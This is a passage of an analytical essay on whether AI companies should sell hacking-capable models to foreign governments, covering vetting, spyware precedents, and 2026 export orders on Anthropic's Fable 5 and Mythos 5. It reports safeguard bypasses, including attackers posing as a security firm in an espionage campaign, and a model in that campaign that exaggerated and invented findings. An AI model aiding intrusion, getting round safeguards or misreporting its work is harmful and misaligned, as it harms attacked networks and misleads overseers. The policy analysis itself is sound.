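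Khan's nuclear technology spread more slowly than a leaked AI model would, and its spread was easier to interrupt. A country that wants to enrich uranium needs thousands of precisely made parts and people who know how to run them. Libya had bought equipment for years and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Because the equipment travelled by ship, investigators could intercept it. A leaked model would travel as a file, and its next holder would need only chips to run it, which many countries already have. A closer parallel is the set of electronic weapon designs that investigators later found on computers belonging to members of the network in Switzerland. Investigators could destroy those copies but couldn't be sure that there were no others.

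Nuclear weapon designs also stay dangerous for much longer than hacking models. A bomb built from a 1960s design would still destroy a city, while a hacking model may be nearly harmless to a well-maintained network within a year or two, and an open-weight model of equal ability may be available even sooner. If a free equivalent will appear six months after the sale, the company is answerable mainly for what later holders do in those six months. That is much shorter than the decades Khan's customers spent using what he sold them, but it is also when the fewest defenders have patched their systems.

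## Whether vetting, conditions and withdrawal make a sale acceptable

Suppose the energy ministry offers to accept any conditions the company likes. It will open its records, promise in writing to use the model only on its own grid, and let the company end the arrangement if it breaks that promise. A dishonest ministry may have as little to lose by agreeing as an honest one, so the company has to work out which conditions would make a difference if the ministry were lying.

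A supplier can check the buyer before the deal, ask for promises about use, give most customers a weaker version, add safeguards, monitor the use, and withdraw the capability if something goes wrong. How well each measure works depends on the form of transfer.

| Condition | Model weights | Chips | Tool on the buyer's computers | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the buyer | Only before delivery | Before delivery, then by inspection | Before delivery and at each update | Before and during use |
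| Promises about use | Hard to verify | Inspectors can verify where the chips are, but not easily what they run | Hard to verify | The supplier can compare them with the requests |
| A weaker version | Works until the buyer improves it | Works, though the buyer can link more chips | Works until the buyer modifies it | Works |
| Safeguards | The buyer can remove them | Few exist | A skilled buyer can often remove them | Work most of the time |
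| Monitoring | None | Location at best | Only if the tool reports back | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | Impossible once shipped | The supplier can stop updates | Immediate |

Know-how behaves much like weights, and a service is safer than hosted access on almost every row.

### Checking the buyer

Imagine that 1,000 organisations apply to use the flaw-finding model and 20 of them mean harm. The company's check stops 90 per cent of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the honest ones. The company then refuses 116 applicants, of whom 18 mean harm and 98 (about 84 per cent) are honest. It approves the other 884, including two who mean harm. Most refusals are mistakes even though the check is fairly accurate, because honest applicants are much more common than harmful ones.

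Whether two harmful buyers are too many depends on what they can do. Let b be the average benefit to an honest buyer, and M the average harm done by a harmful buyer who gets through, counting those whose attacks fail. Supplying the 884 does more good than harm if:

882b > 2M, or M < 441b

If the average honest buyer avoids $1 million of damage by using the model, the average harmful buyer would have to cause more than $441 million to cancel the benefit. The blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Even at the lower figure, the benefit would disappear if each harmful buyer had an 11 per cent chance of causing such a blackout. A model that drafts emails could hardly do that much damage, so the same check would be good enough for it.

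The check is worth having in either case. It turns away 98 honest buyers and 18 harmful ones, so it does more good than harm whenever a misuse does more than about 5.4 times as much damage as an honest buyer gains. How much protection it gives depends on who applies and how often.

| Case | Honest buyers approved | Harmful buyers approved | Harm per misuse that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
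| No check | 980 | 20 | 49b |
| The check above | 882 | 2 | 441b |
| Refused harmful applicants try up to three times | 882 | about 5.4 | about 163b |
| 200 of the 1,000 mean harm | 720 | 20 | 36b |
| Two independent checks | about 794 | 0.2 on average | about 3,970b |

In the third row, honest applicants give up after one refusal, while harmful ones reapply under new names, with a 10 per cent chance of approval each time. This assumption is pessimistic about honest applicants but probably realistic about an intelligence service. The fourth row matters to any supplier with a reputation for lax checks, because such a supplier will attract more of the people it should refuse.

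A second check of a buyer is very useful only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. An intelligence service that has set up a front company with plausible accounts has probably given it plausible staff as well. Using nationality as a proxy for intention would add little, since the service can also choose the company's country.

If the company sells the weights, it also has to count harm done by anyone who later obtains a copy, which makes M larger. If it sells hosted access, M is smaller when the company catches some misuse in time. If monitoring stops half the misuse, the threshold doubles to 882b. The same check can therefore be adequate for hosted access but not for weights.

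### What buyers' and sellers' promises were worth in the spyware trade

The company could next ask the ministry to sign a promise about how it will use the model. Makers of spyware, which secretly takes over a person's phone or computer, have relied on such promises for years. Their trade is the closest precedent for the ministry's request, because they also sell governments a way into other people's devices and say it is for protection.

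Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold a spyware system to police forces and intelligence services. Under its published policy, it would not sell to governments blacklisted by bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, and would stop supporting customers who abused the product. In early 2015 it told UN investigators that it was not then selling to Sudan, which was under a UN arms embargo. That may have been literally true, but in July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including a 2012 invoice to Sudan's intelligence service for €480,000. The files also contained the spyware's source code, so Hacking Team had lost control of the spyware itself as well as how its customers used it.

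Israel's NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware only to governments. It has argued that police and intelligence agencies use Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security. Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 after attackers used Pegasus against 1,400 WhatsApp users. NSO replied that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. An appeals judge called this an "easy case" and held that licensing the spyware and supporting its users did not make NSO immune, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021).

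For years NSO also said that it could not see whom its customers targeted unless they handed over their records for an investigation. A supplier in that position cannot rely much on a customer's promise. Someone outside usually has to discover the abuse first, and the victims, who are best placed to report it, often don't know that anyone has hacked their phones.

WhatsApp won the case in late 2024, and in October 2025 the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. She also cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, as CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports. NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the damages and the ban, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening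 malicious links, and asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) noted that NSO was still on a US government blacklist.

Hamilton refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026) explains in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical traces that Meta associated with NSO. WhatsApp wouldn't describe its methods in detail, because spyware makers could use the description to avoid detection. Hamilton decided that the remaining evidence was not "clear and convincing". Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, objected that requiring such disclosures would let the whole industry escape punishment.

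An AI supplier could face the same choice if a ministry denied breaking its promise, because publishing the evidence might teach attackers how the monitoring works. But a supplier of hosted access can close an account on a strong suspicion, without first persuading a judge, and argue about the contract afterwards. This makes a promise much easier to enforce, though it also exposes an honest ministry to the supplier's mistakes.

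### Sanctions and convictions

Governments can punish sellers who break the rules, but the case of Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, suggests that the punishment may not last. The United States sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa in 2024. A letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026) cites a Google analysis from December 3, 2025, which found that Intellexa had evaded the restrictions and was still selling. On December 30, the US Treasury took three people off the sanctions list.

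The US Treasury lifted sanctions on Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou, three executives tied to the spyware maker Intellexa (The Record, *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*). It described the removals as part of its normal administrative process (Insurance Journal, *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware*, 2026). The Treasury may have had good reasons that it did not publish, but other sellers could reasonably conclude that sanctions might end while the business they were meant to stop continued.

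Two months later a Greek court convicted Hamou and three others, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, over the illegal wiretapping of ministers, military officers and journalists, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). It sentenced each of them to more than 126 years in prison but suspended the sentences pending an appeal. The charges were misdemeanours. Dilian said he planned to contest the verdict, according to Reuters' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling* (2026).

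Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026) reports that Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials in July 2024. Greek courts have therefore so far blamed people on the selling side but no public officials. This should worry any supplier that hopes to pass responsibility to a government by getting its signature.

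This record exaggerates how often promises fail, because journalists investigate abuses and rarely report on police forces that use spyware only on kidnappers. Court papers unsealed in November 2024 also showed that NSO had cut off ten governments for abusing Pegasus. But it did so after the abuse, and a government that loses one supplier can look for another. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in the spyware market across 42 countries.

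### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Governments tried to regulate the trade in surveillance tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list of items their exporters need permission to sell. They wanted to stop Western companies from supplying them to governments that abuse human rights.

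The definition covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or change how the device runs. The controls apply to the systems that create, deliver or command such software, and to the technology for developing it.

Security researchers objected that they use similar methods to find flaws and might need a licence to tell a foreign manufacturer about one. In 2017 the participating states exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015, withdrew it after heavy criticism, and did not bring one into force until 2022.

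The arrangement isn't legally binding, and each state decides on its own licences. Italy, a participant, gave Hacking Team a licence covering many countries and revoked it only in 2016, after the leak. Israel doesn't participate but largely follows the arrangement's lists, and its defence ministry approved NSO's exports. In both cases officials could have refused exports but mostly approved them. The controls were still of some use, because requiring a licence allowed Italy to revoke it later.

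The 2013 export controls on intrusion tools would probably miss the flaw-finding model. A general-purpose model is not "specially designed" to defeat a device's protections, however good it is at doing so. If the company built a narrow attack tool on top of the model, the tool might need a licence while the more capable model underneath did not. The wording suited a market in which people had to write each intrusion tool deliberately.

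### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

A supplier can give most customers a less capable version instead of trusting their word. Anthropic did this in stages in 2026. In April it offered its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders under Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

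By early June the roughly 50 partner organisations had found over 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. A short list of well-known companies is a much safer pool of applicants than the thousand in the worked example, so safety depends less on the check.

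Even so, Fortune (2026) reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model continuously but not for attacks. Anthropic had checked its partners, but the weakness was among its own suppliers. A company that asks the ministry for proof of good security should expect the ministry to ask for the same proof in return.

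On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic planned to let other security organisations apply for Mythos 5 more systematically. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access for vetted researchers, governments and companies.

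Staging gives defenders time to make repairs and lets a supplier learn from a small group before taking a larger risk. The ministry could benefit without becoming a partner, because many partners make software it uses. But nobody in the programme is likely to look for flaws in control equipment that only a few small countries still run.

Fable 5 is a weaker version in a limited sense, because it is safer than Mythos 5 only while Anthropic runs it and controls what reaches the user. A slower chip, by contrast, stays slow, and a smaller model stays less capable until somebody pays to train it further.

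### What safeguards can and can't do

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When one detects a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat the safeguards and found none, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

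Like a check on buyers, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and reducing one usually increases the other. Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that somebody who gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. After Amazon's researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that method more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

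This trade-off is reasonable for the general public, most of whom never need to find a flaw in anyone's software, but it doesn't suit the ministry. The ministry wants to look for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic counts among the ambiguous requests that Fable 5 blocks. To help the ministry with its grid, a version would have to do what the safeguards prevent, so any version that is safe to provide without knowing much about the ministry would be nearly useless for that purpose.

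Safeguards therefore protect the public from most customers, but they can't settle whether to sell to a buyer who needs the dangerous ability itself. With such a buyer, the company has to rely mainly on vetting the buyer before the sale and on what it can see afterwards.

### Monitoring and the espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's terms already forbade hacking, and it did not offer its models in China, but neither condition stopped the group. The attackers also got past the safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes.

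Monitoring worked, though late. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the campaign in September, spent about ten days working out its extent, closed accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations.

By then the model had been searching for weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting stolen data at technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the model exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work by hand. That slowed them down, but suppliers should not rely on such errors as a safeguard.

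The ministry would be easier to monitor than an anonymous customer. It could give the company a list of its own equipment and network addresses, and the company's software could then block any request aimed at a system not on the list, enforcing a promise that would otherwise be hard to verify. But if the neighbouring country uses the same control equipment, the ministry could study its own copy to learn how to attack the neighbour's. Its requests would look the same whether it meant to repair a flaw or exploit it.

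The company could partly close that gap by sending every flaw the model finds to the equipment's manufacturer after a fixed period. The ministry could then not keep secret ways into its neighbour's grid for long. An honest ministry would have little reason to object if it had time to repair its own equipment first.

Monitoring also has a drawback for honest buyers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it logs any human access to the data and does not train on it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that a government may also be able to see data kept for safety monitoring. In the ministry's case, a foreign company would hold a month's record of the weakest points in a national power grid. The ministry could reasonably insist that the data stay in a country both sides trust, or that an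 independent inspector do the monitoring.

### How fast a supplier would have to withdraw

Withdrawal limits harm that builds up over time. In the earlier example of a model that enables 10 units of harm a year for five years, a supplier that notices after three months and closes the account prevents 47.5 of the 50 units. Espionage and police surveillance roughly fit this pattern, since each extra month brings new victims.

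A blackout is different, because most of the harm may come in one night and an attacker can prepare quickly. Axios reports that in a recent test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. If the ministry spent an afternoon preparing an attack and launched it that evening, a supplier that reviewed its logs every Friday would close the account several days too late. For sudden harms, the supplier needs automatic monitoring that can interrupt the work. The threat of withdrawal helps mainly by deterring a buyer who wants to keep the model.

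The threat of withdrawal deters a buyer only if the buyer believes it. A company that earns a tenth of its revenue from one government will hesitate to close that government's account, and the government knows this. The company can make the threat more credible by writing the grounds for withdrawal into the contract and giving the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on the sale.

The deterrent also weakens if buyers lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, because a buyer that expects to lose access whatever it does has less reason to behave well. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic suspended its models under the US order of June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs.

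### Conditions that survive a broken promise

One way to judge a condition is to imagine that the ministry ignores it from the first day. If the ministry holds the model's weights and has promised to use them only on its own grid, the promise does not stop it from using them elsewhere, and the company may never find out. Safeguards that the ministry can remove have the same weakness, as does a contract that lets the company "terminate" the ministry's use of a file it has already copied. None of these conditions should justify approving a sale that would otherwise be refused.

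If a ministry with hosted access ignores the rules from the first day, software blocks its requests aimed at foreign networks, and the provider's staff can close its account. The ministry might still misuse the model, but it would find this harder and would risk losing access. These conditions lower the expected harm, so they can make an otherwise unacceptable transfer acceptable. If the model truly lacks the dangerous ability, the ministry can't misuse that ability either, at least until it retrains the model.

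Checking the buyer is harder to classify. The ministry can't undo a good check by changing its mind later, but it can make the result out of date. The worked example suggests estimating how much a check reduces the risk, then asking whether the remaining risk is small enough for the particular capability. A supplier that treats a check as proof of good character will approve too many sales.

Most of a promise's value depends on the conditions around it. If the ministry has promised to use the model only on listed equipment, monitors know what to look for, and closing the account over a violation is fairer. The promise may also help an engineer inside the ministry who wants to refuse an improper order. Monitoring is useful only if someone is willing to act on the results.

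Weak conditions can increase the danger by persuading a company to make a sale it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the company would refuse to sell the weights because they carry a 10 per cent risk of misuse. The ministry then signs a promise that reduces the risk to 9 per cent, and the sales director, reassured, approves the sale. Unless the ministry would have got an equivalent model elsewhere, the sale creates a 9 per cent risk that a refusal would have avoided.

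It would probably be acceptable to sell hosted access to an ordinary energy ministry with a decent record if the access is limited to the ministry's own equipment and monitored automatically, reporting of flaws is compulsory, and the grounds for withdrawal are agreed. These conditions are not enough if the company has good evidence that the ministry's government plans to attack its neighbour's grid, because the ministry could learn what it needs from its own equipment before the manufacturer repairs the flaw. If the ministry will accept only the weights, the company should decide as though the ministry had promised nothing.

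## Who may decide, and what is owed to those refused

Suppose the company gives the energy ministry monitored hosted access on those terms. Three days later, when half the grid has been checked, the company's own government orders it to cut off every foreigner. The ministry has broken no promise, and the company thinks the order is a mistake. Anthropic and its foreign customers were in much the same position in June 2026.

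### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

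Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three rival explanations for the order. Some people blamed the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Others thought Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Still others saw the order as part of a quarrel with the Pentagon, which had objected when Anthropic tried to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

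The administration says Amazon raised its concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed no other department had reviewed the order. An ordinary licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but a letter of this kind does not have to.

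Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government had described the bypass only verbally, and that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could do. It argued that no developer can stop every narrow bypass, so recalling models on this ground would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

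The order was easier to defend on its first day than on its tenth. On June 12 the models were three days old and somebody had reported a bypass. Because a shutdown is easy to reverse and a successful attack on a hospital isn't, a cautious official could reasonably have stopped access for a few days to find out more. But testing the bypass and explaining the concern should not take weeks, and every extra day harmed defenders who had done nothing wrong. Nationality was also a poor way to choose whom to cut off. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a Canadian hospital would have lost Fable 5 while an American criminal kept it.

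On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until June 30, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

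By then Anthropic had blocked the reported bypass and promised the government earlier access to new models, quicker reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official research, as it said when it restored the models.

### The government's part in choosing who gets early access

An executive order of June 2 had already called for a voluntary scheme in which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

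In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations got access to frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, explains that this covered the partner lists of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House said that participation was voluntary, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best models for nearly three weeks will find it hard to decline.

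If the report is right, the energy ministry would need approval from both the company and the American government, and might never learn which of them had turned it down. It could then do little to improve its next application.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department can require a licence for an export, but it isn't clear that Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a user in Toronto. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It had never used one against every foreigner in the world, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China.

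Two kinds of export under American law might apply. One is sending an item abroad. The other is a "deemed export", which means releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably be a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

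The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access. The bill would hardly be needed if the department already had that power.

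The government's best reply is that access does release some of the technology, though slowly, if a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled person can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports leave out finished programs. It would be odd to treat the laborious copying of a model more strictly.

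The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested, as a different basis, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This fits the danger better than a rule about whole models. If the flaw-finding model writes working attack code for a particular substation, the supplier has transferred something dangerous, but a summary of a safety manual is harmless whoever reads it. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention individual answers.

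The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models this good at hacking could pose a real risk if those services had them, but finds no precedent for using the rule against people of every nationality. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made it much less urgent for a court to settle the question.

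Whatever the courts decide, hosted access can be as dangerous as many things that are clearly exports. A ministry that can send a model unlimited requests without safeguards can use it to plan an attack without having the model file. Congress therefore has good reason to give the government some power over hosted access. But that doesn't show that officials already had this power, and stretching an old law in an emergency avoids the debate about limits that a new law would require.

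### China's draft rules of October 2026

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published Notice No. 48 with the Ministry of Science and Technology on October 16. The notice proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's list of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15 and set no date for a final version. But one part applied immediately. Until a revised list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the recipient, the destination and the intended use.

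The proposed bans cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, says they also cover models trained on core data, the most sensitive class of Chinese data, and high-performing AI agents made mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI that helps find software flaws is on the less severe list, so its exporter would need a licence.

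The draft also restricts the core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Rong names three Chinese models above the size threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below it but meets the ranking condition. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it covers ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not released, but not the open models.

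In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report that future open releases would need a licence, which the ministry's spokesperson said they would get automatically. The spokesperson also said that the controls on large models don't cover hosted access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. They do cover installing a restricted model on computers abroad, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary defending the draft, Yuyuan Tantian reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences.

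| | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Two models from one company | 40 technologies from any exporter |
| Foreigners using a hosted model | Licence required | No licence required |
| Weights for one foreign buyer | Licence required | Licence required above the thresholds |
| Publishing the weights | Not at issue, since Anthropic kept them | Automatic licence |
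| How suppliers learned of it | A private letter with immediate effect | A published draft with a month for comments |

Suppose the energy ministry's supplier were Chinese. It would need permission to send the weights to the ministry, but an automatic licence would let it publish the same weights for everyone, including the ministry. This is a backwards way to prevent misuse. The spokesperson justified the AI controls partly by the danger that "non-state actors" might obtain such tools, and open release is the easiest way for them to get them.

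The draft makes more sense as a way to keep control of valuable technology. Rong connects it to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. The 40 technologies also include methods of making solar cells, which can't be used to attack a city. The Chinese trade professor Cui Fan says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the list can prevent China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

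Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that, under the draft, a model leaves the top ten when better ones overtake it, and that the ministry plans to adjust the list as technology develops. Controls on hacking models should expire in a similar way, because an attacker gains little from a restricted model once a free one is as good.

### Companies, governments and international bodies

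Froman thinks June 2026 settled one issue: governments, not companies, will determine when a model is too dangerous. That is probably right as a description of American practice. Whether governments should decide depends on what they know, whom they answer to and what they stand to gain.

| Decision-maker | What it knows | Whom it answers to | What could bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The model very well, the buyer poorly | Shareholders, customers and courts | It earns money from the sale |
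| Supplier's government | Secret intelligence about buyers, and the results of its own tests | Its own citizens, legislators or ruling party | It wants allies, markets and an advantage over rivals |
| International body | What its members and the companies share | Its member states | Powerful members can block decisions against them |

In June, Anthropic could test whether weaker models found the same flaws, but it could not know whether a foreign intelligence service was already preparing to use the bypass. The government might have known that, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also test models. It would have been sensible for the two to compare evidence before the order took effect, or in the following days if the danger seemed too urgent to wait.

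Accountability is a better reason for giving governments the last word. If the company misjudges the ministry, the people in the neighbouring country who lose power aren't its customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. They can't vote in the supplier's country either, but their government can complain to the supplier's government. Legislators can also summon officials for public questioning, a power that customers don't have over a company's chief executive. Members of Congress questioned Kessler this way about the June order, and the senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

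A government that decides in secret gives up much of this advantage. Exporters in China, which has no competitive national elections, could read and criticise the October draft, while Anthropic's customers had to wait four days for Bloomberg to publish the American letter. The secrecy also made the American government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. The order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but the government couldn't easily show this while withholding its reasons.

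Transfers of the most dangerous capabilities should probably require the consent of both the company and the government. The government could block a sale the company wants, and the company could refuse a buyer the government likes, because a licence does not remove the company's share of the blame if the model is used to cause a blackout. Requiring both to consent will stop more honest buyers than requiring only one, which is acceptable for a model that can break into well-defended networks but not for one that mostly drafts letters.

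An international body has less to gain from a particular sale, but no existing one could make these decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement acts only by consensus, and its members include Russia but not China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the present system as a mix of two countries' export offices, companies' terms of service and improvised bargains. They propose that friendly supplier and buyer states begin by agreeing on norms for keeping access open, making exceptions for defenders in emergencies, and not using access as a weapon. A body formed by these states could set criteria and hear complaints long before anyone trusted it to approve sales.

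### States that depend on foreign models

People in countries that can't build such models have the least say. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that these countries face a security problem as well as a commercial one. The most capable models are becoming useful for national cyber defence, and the events of June 2026 showed that a foreign government can withdraw them within days, from allies as well as enemies. Attackers can still use open models or misuse ordinary accounts. A country may therefore lose the best defensive tools while attackers keep tools nearly as good.

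Britain can solve only part of this problem with money. It has strong researchers and a respected testing institute, but its national AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic. Britain can buy computers to run models, but it can't guarantee by itself that American companies will be allowed to keep serving it.

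Relying on another country for AI capabilities has been compared to relying on it for satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China and Russia invested in theirs. Together these alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars. Extra navigation systems do little harm, but every additional holder of a hacking model might misuse or lose it. Supplier states therefore have a selfish reason to make access dependable.

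Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, which is their reply to critics who might call the June order a brief mistake. The reported approval of partner lists supports this claim. They concede that most of the danger lies in the future, since basic failings still explain most successful attacks. They advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, and to have an open-weight fallback.

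All this explains why a dependent country would want secure access, but it doesn't yet show that anyone owes it access. Its need gives it some claim, though a weaker one if ordinary repairs would be enough. It has a further claim if the supplier adds to the danger. A country whose companies publish or carelessly lose hacking models, and which then refuses to help others defend themselves, has made them less safe and left them to deal with the consequences. A company that invites a ministry to build its defences around a model also shouldn't withdraw the model overnight without a serious reason, because the ministry now relies on it, even if the company was free never to offer it.

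### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, addressed a similar problem. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange it as fully as possible. Article VI commits all members, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

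The line between the two groups is arbitrary, since it depends on who had tested a bomb before 1967. But the disadvantaged countries signed the treaty, and the others promised them something in return. The foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 hadn't agreed to such a rule and received nothing in exchange.

A country might accept a rule that denies it a weapon because the rule also denies the weapon to its neighbours. Suppose 100 states, including the ministry's own, could hold the flaw-finding model's weights. Holding them would save the ministry $50 million of damage a year, but each other state that held them would cost it an average of $1 million a year through attacks and leaks. Two of the 100 states are the producers, which keep the weights in any case.

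| Who has the capability | Ministry's yearly gain | Yearly cost from other holders | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
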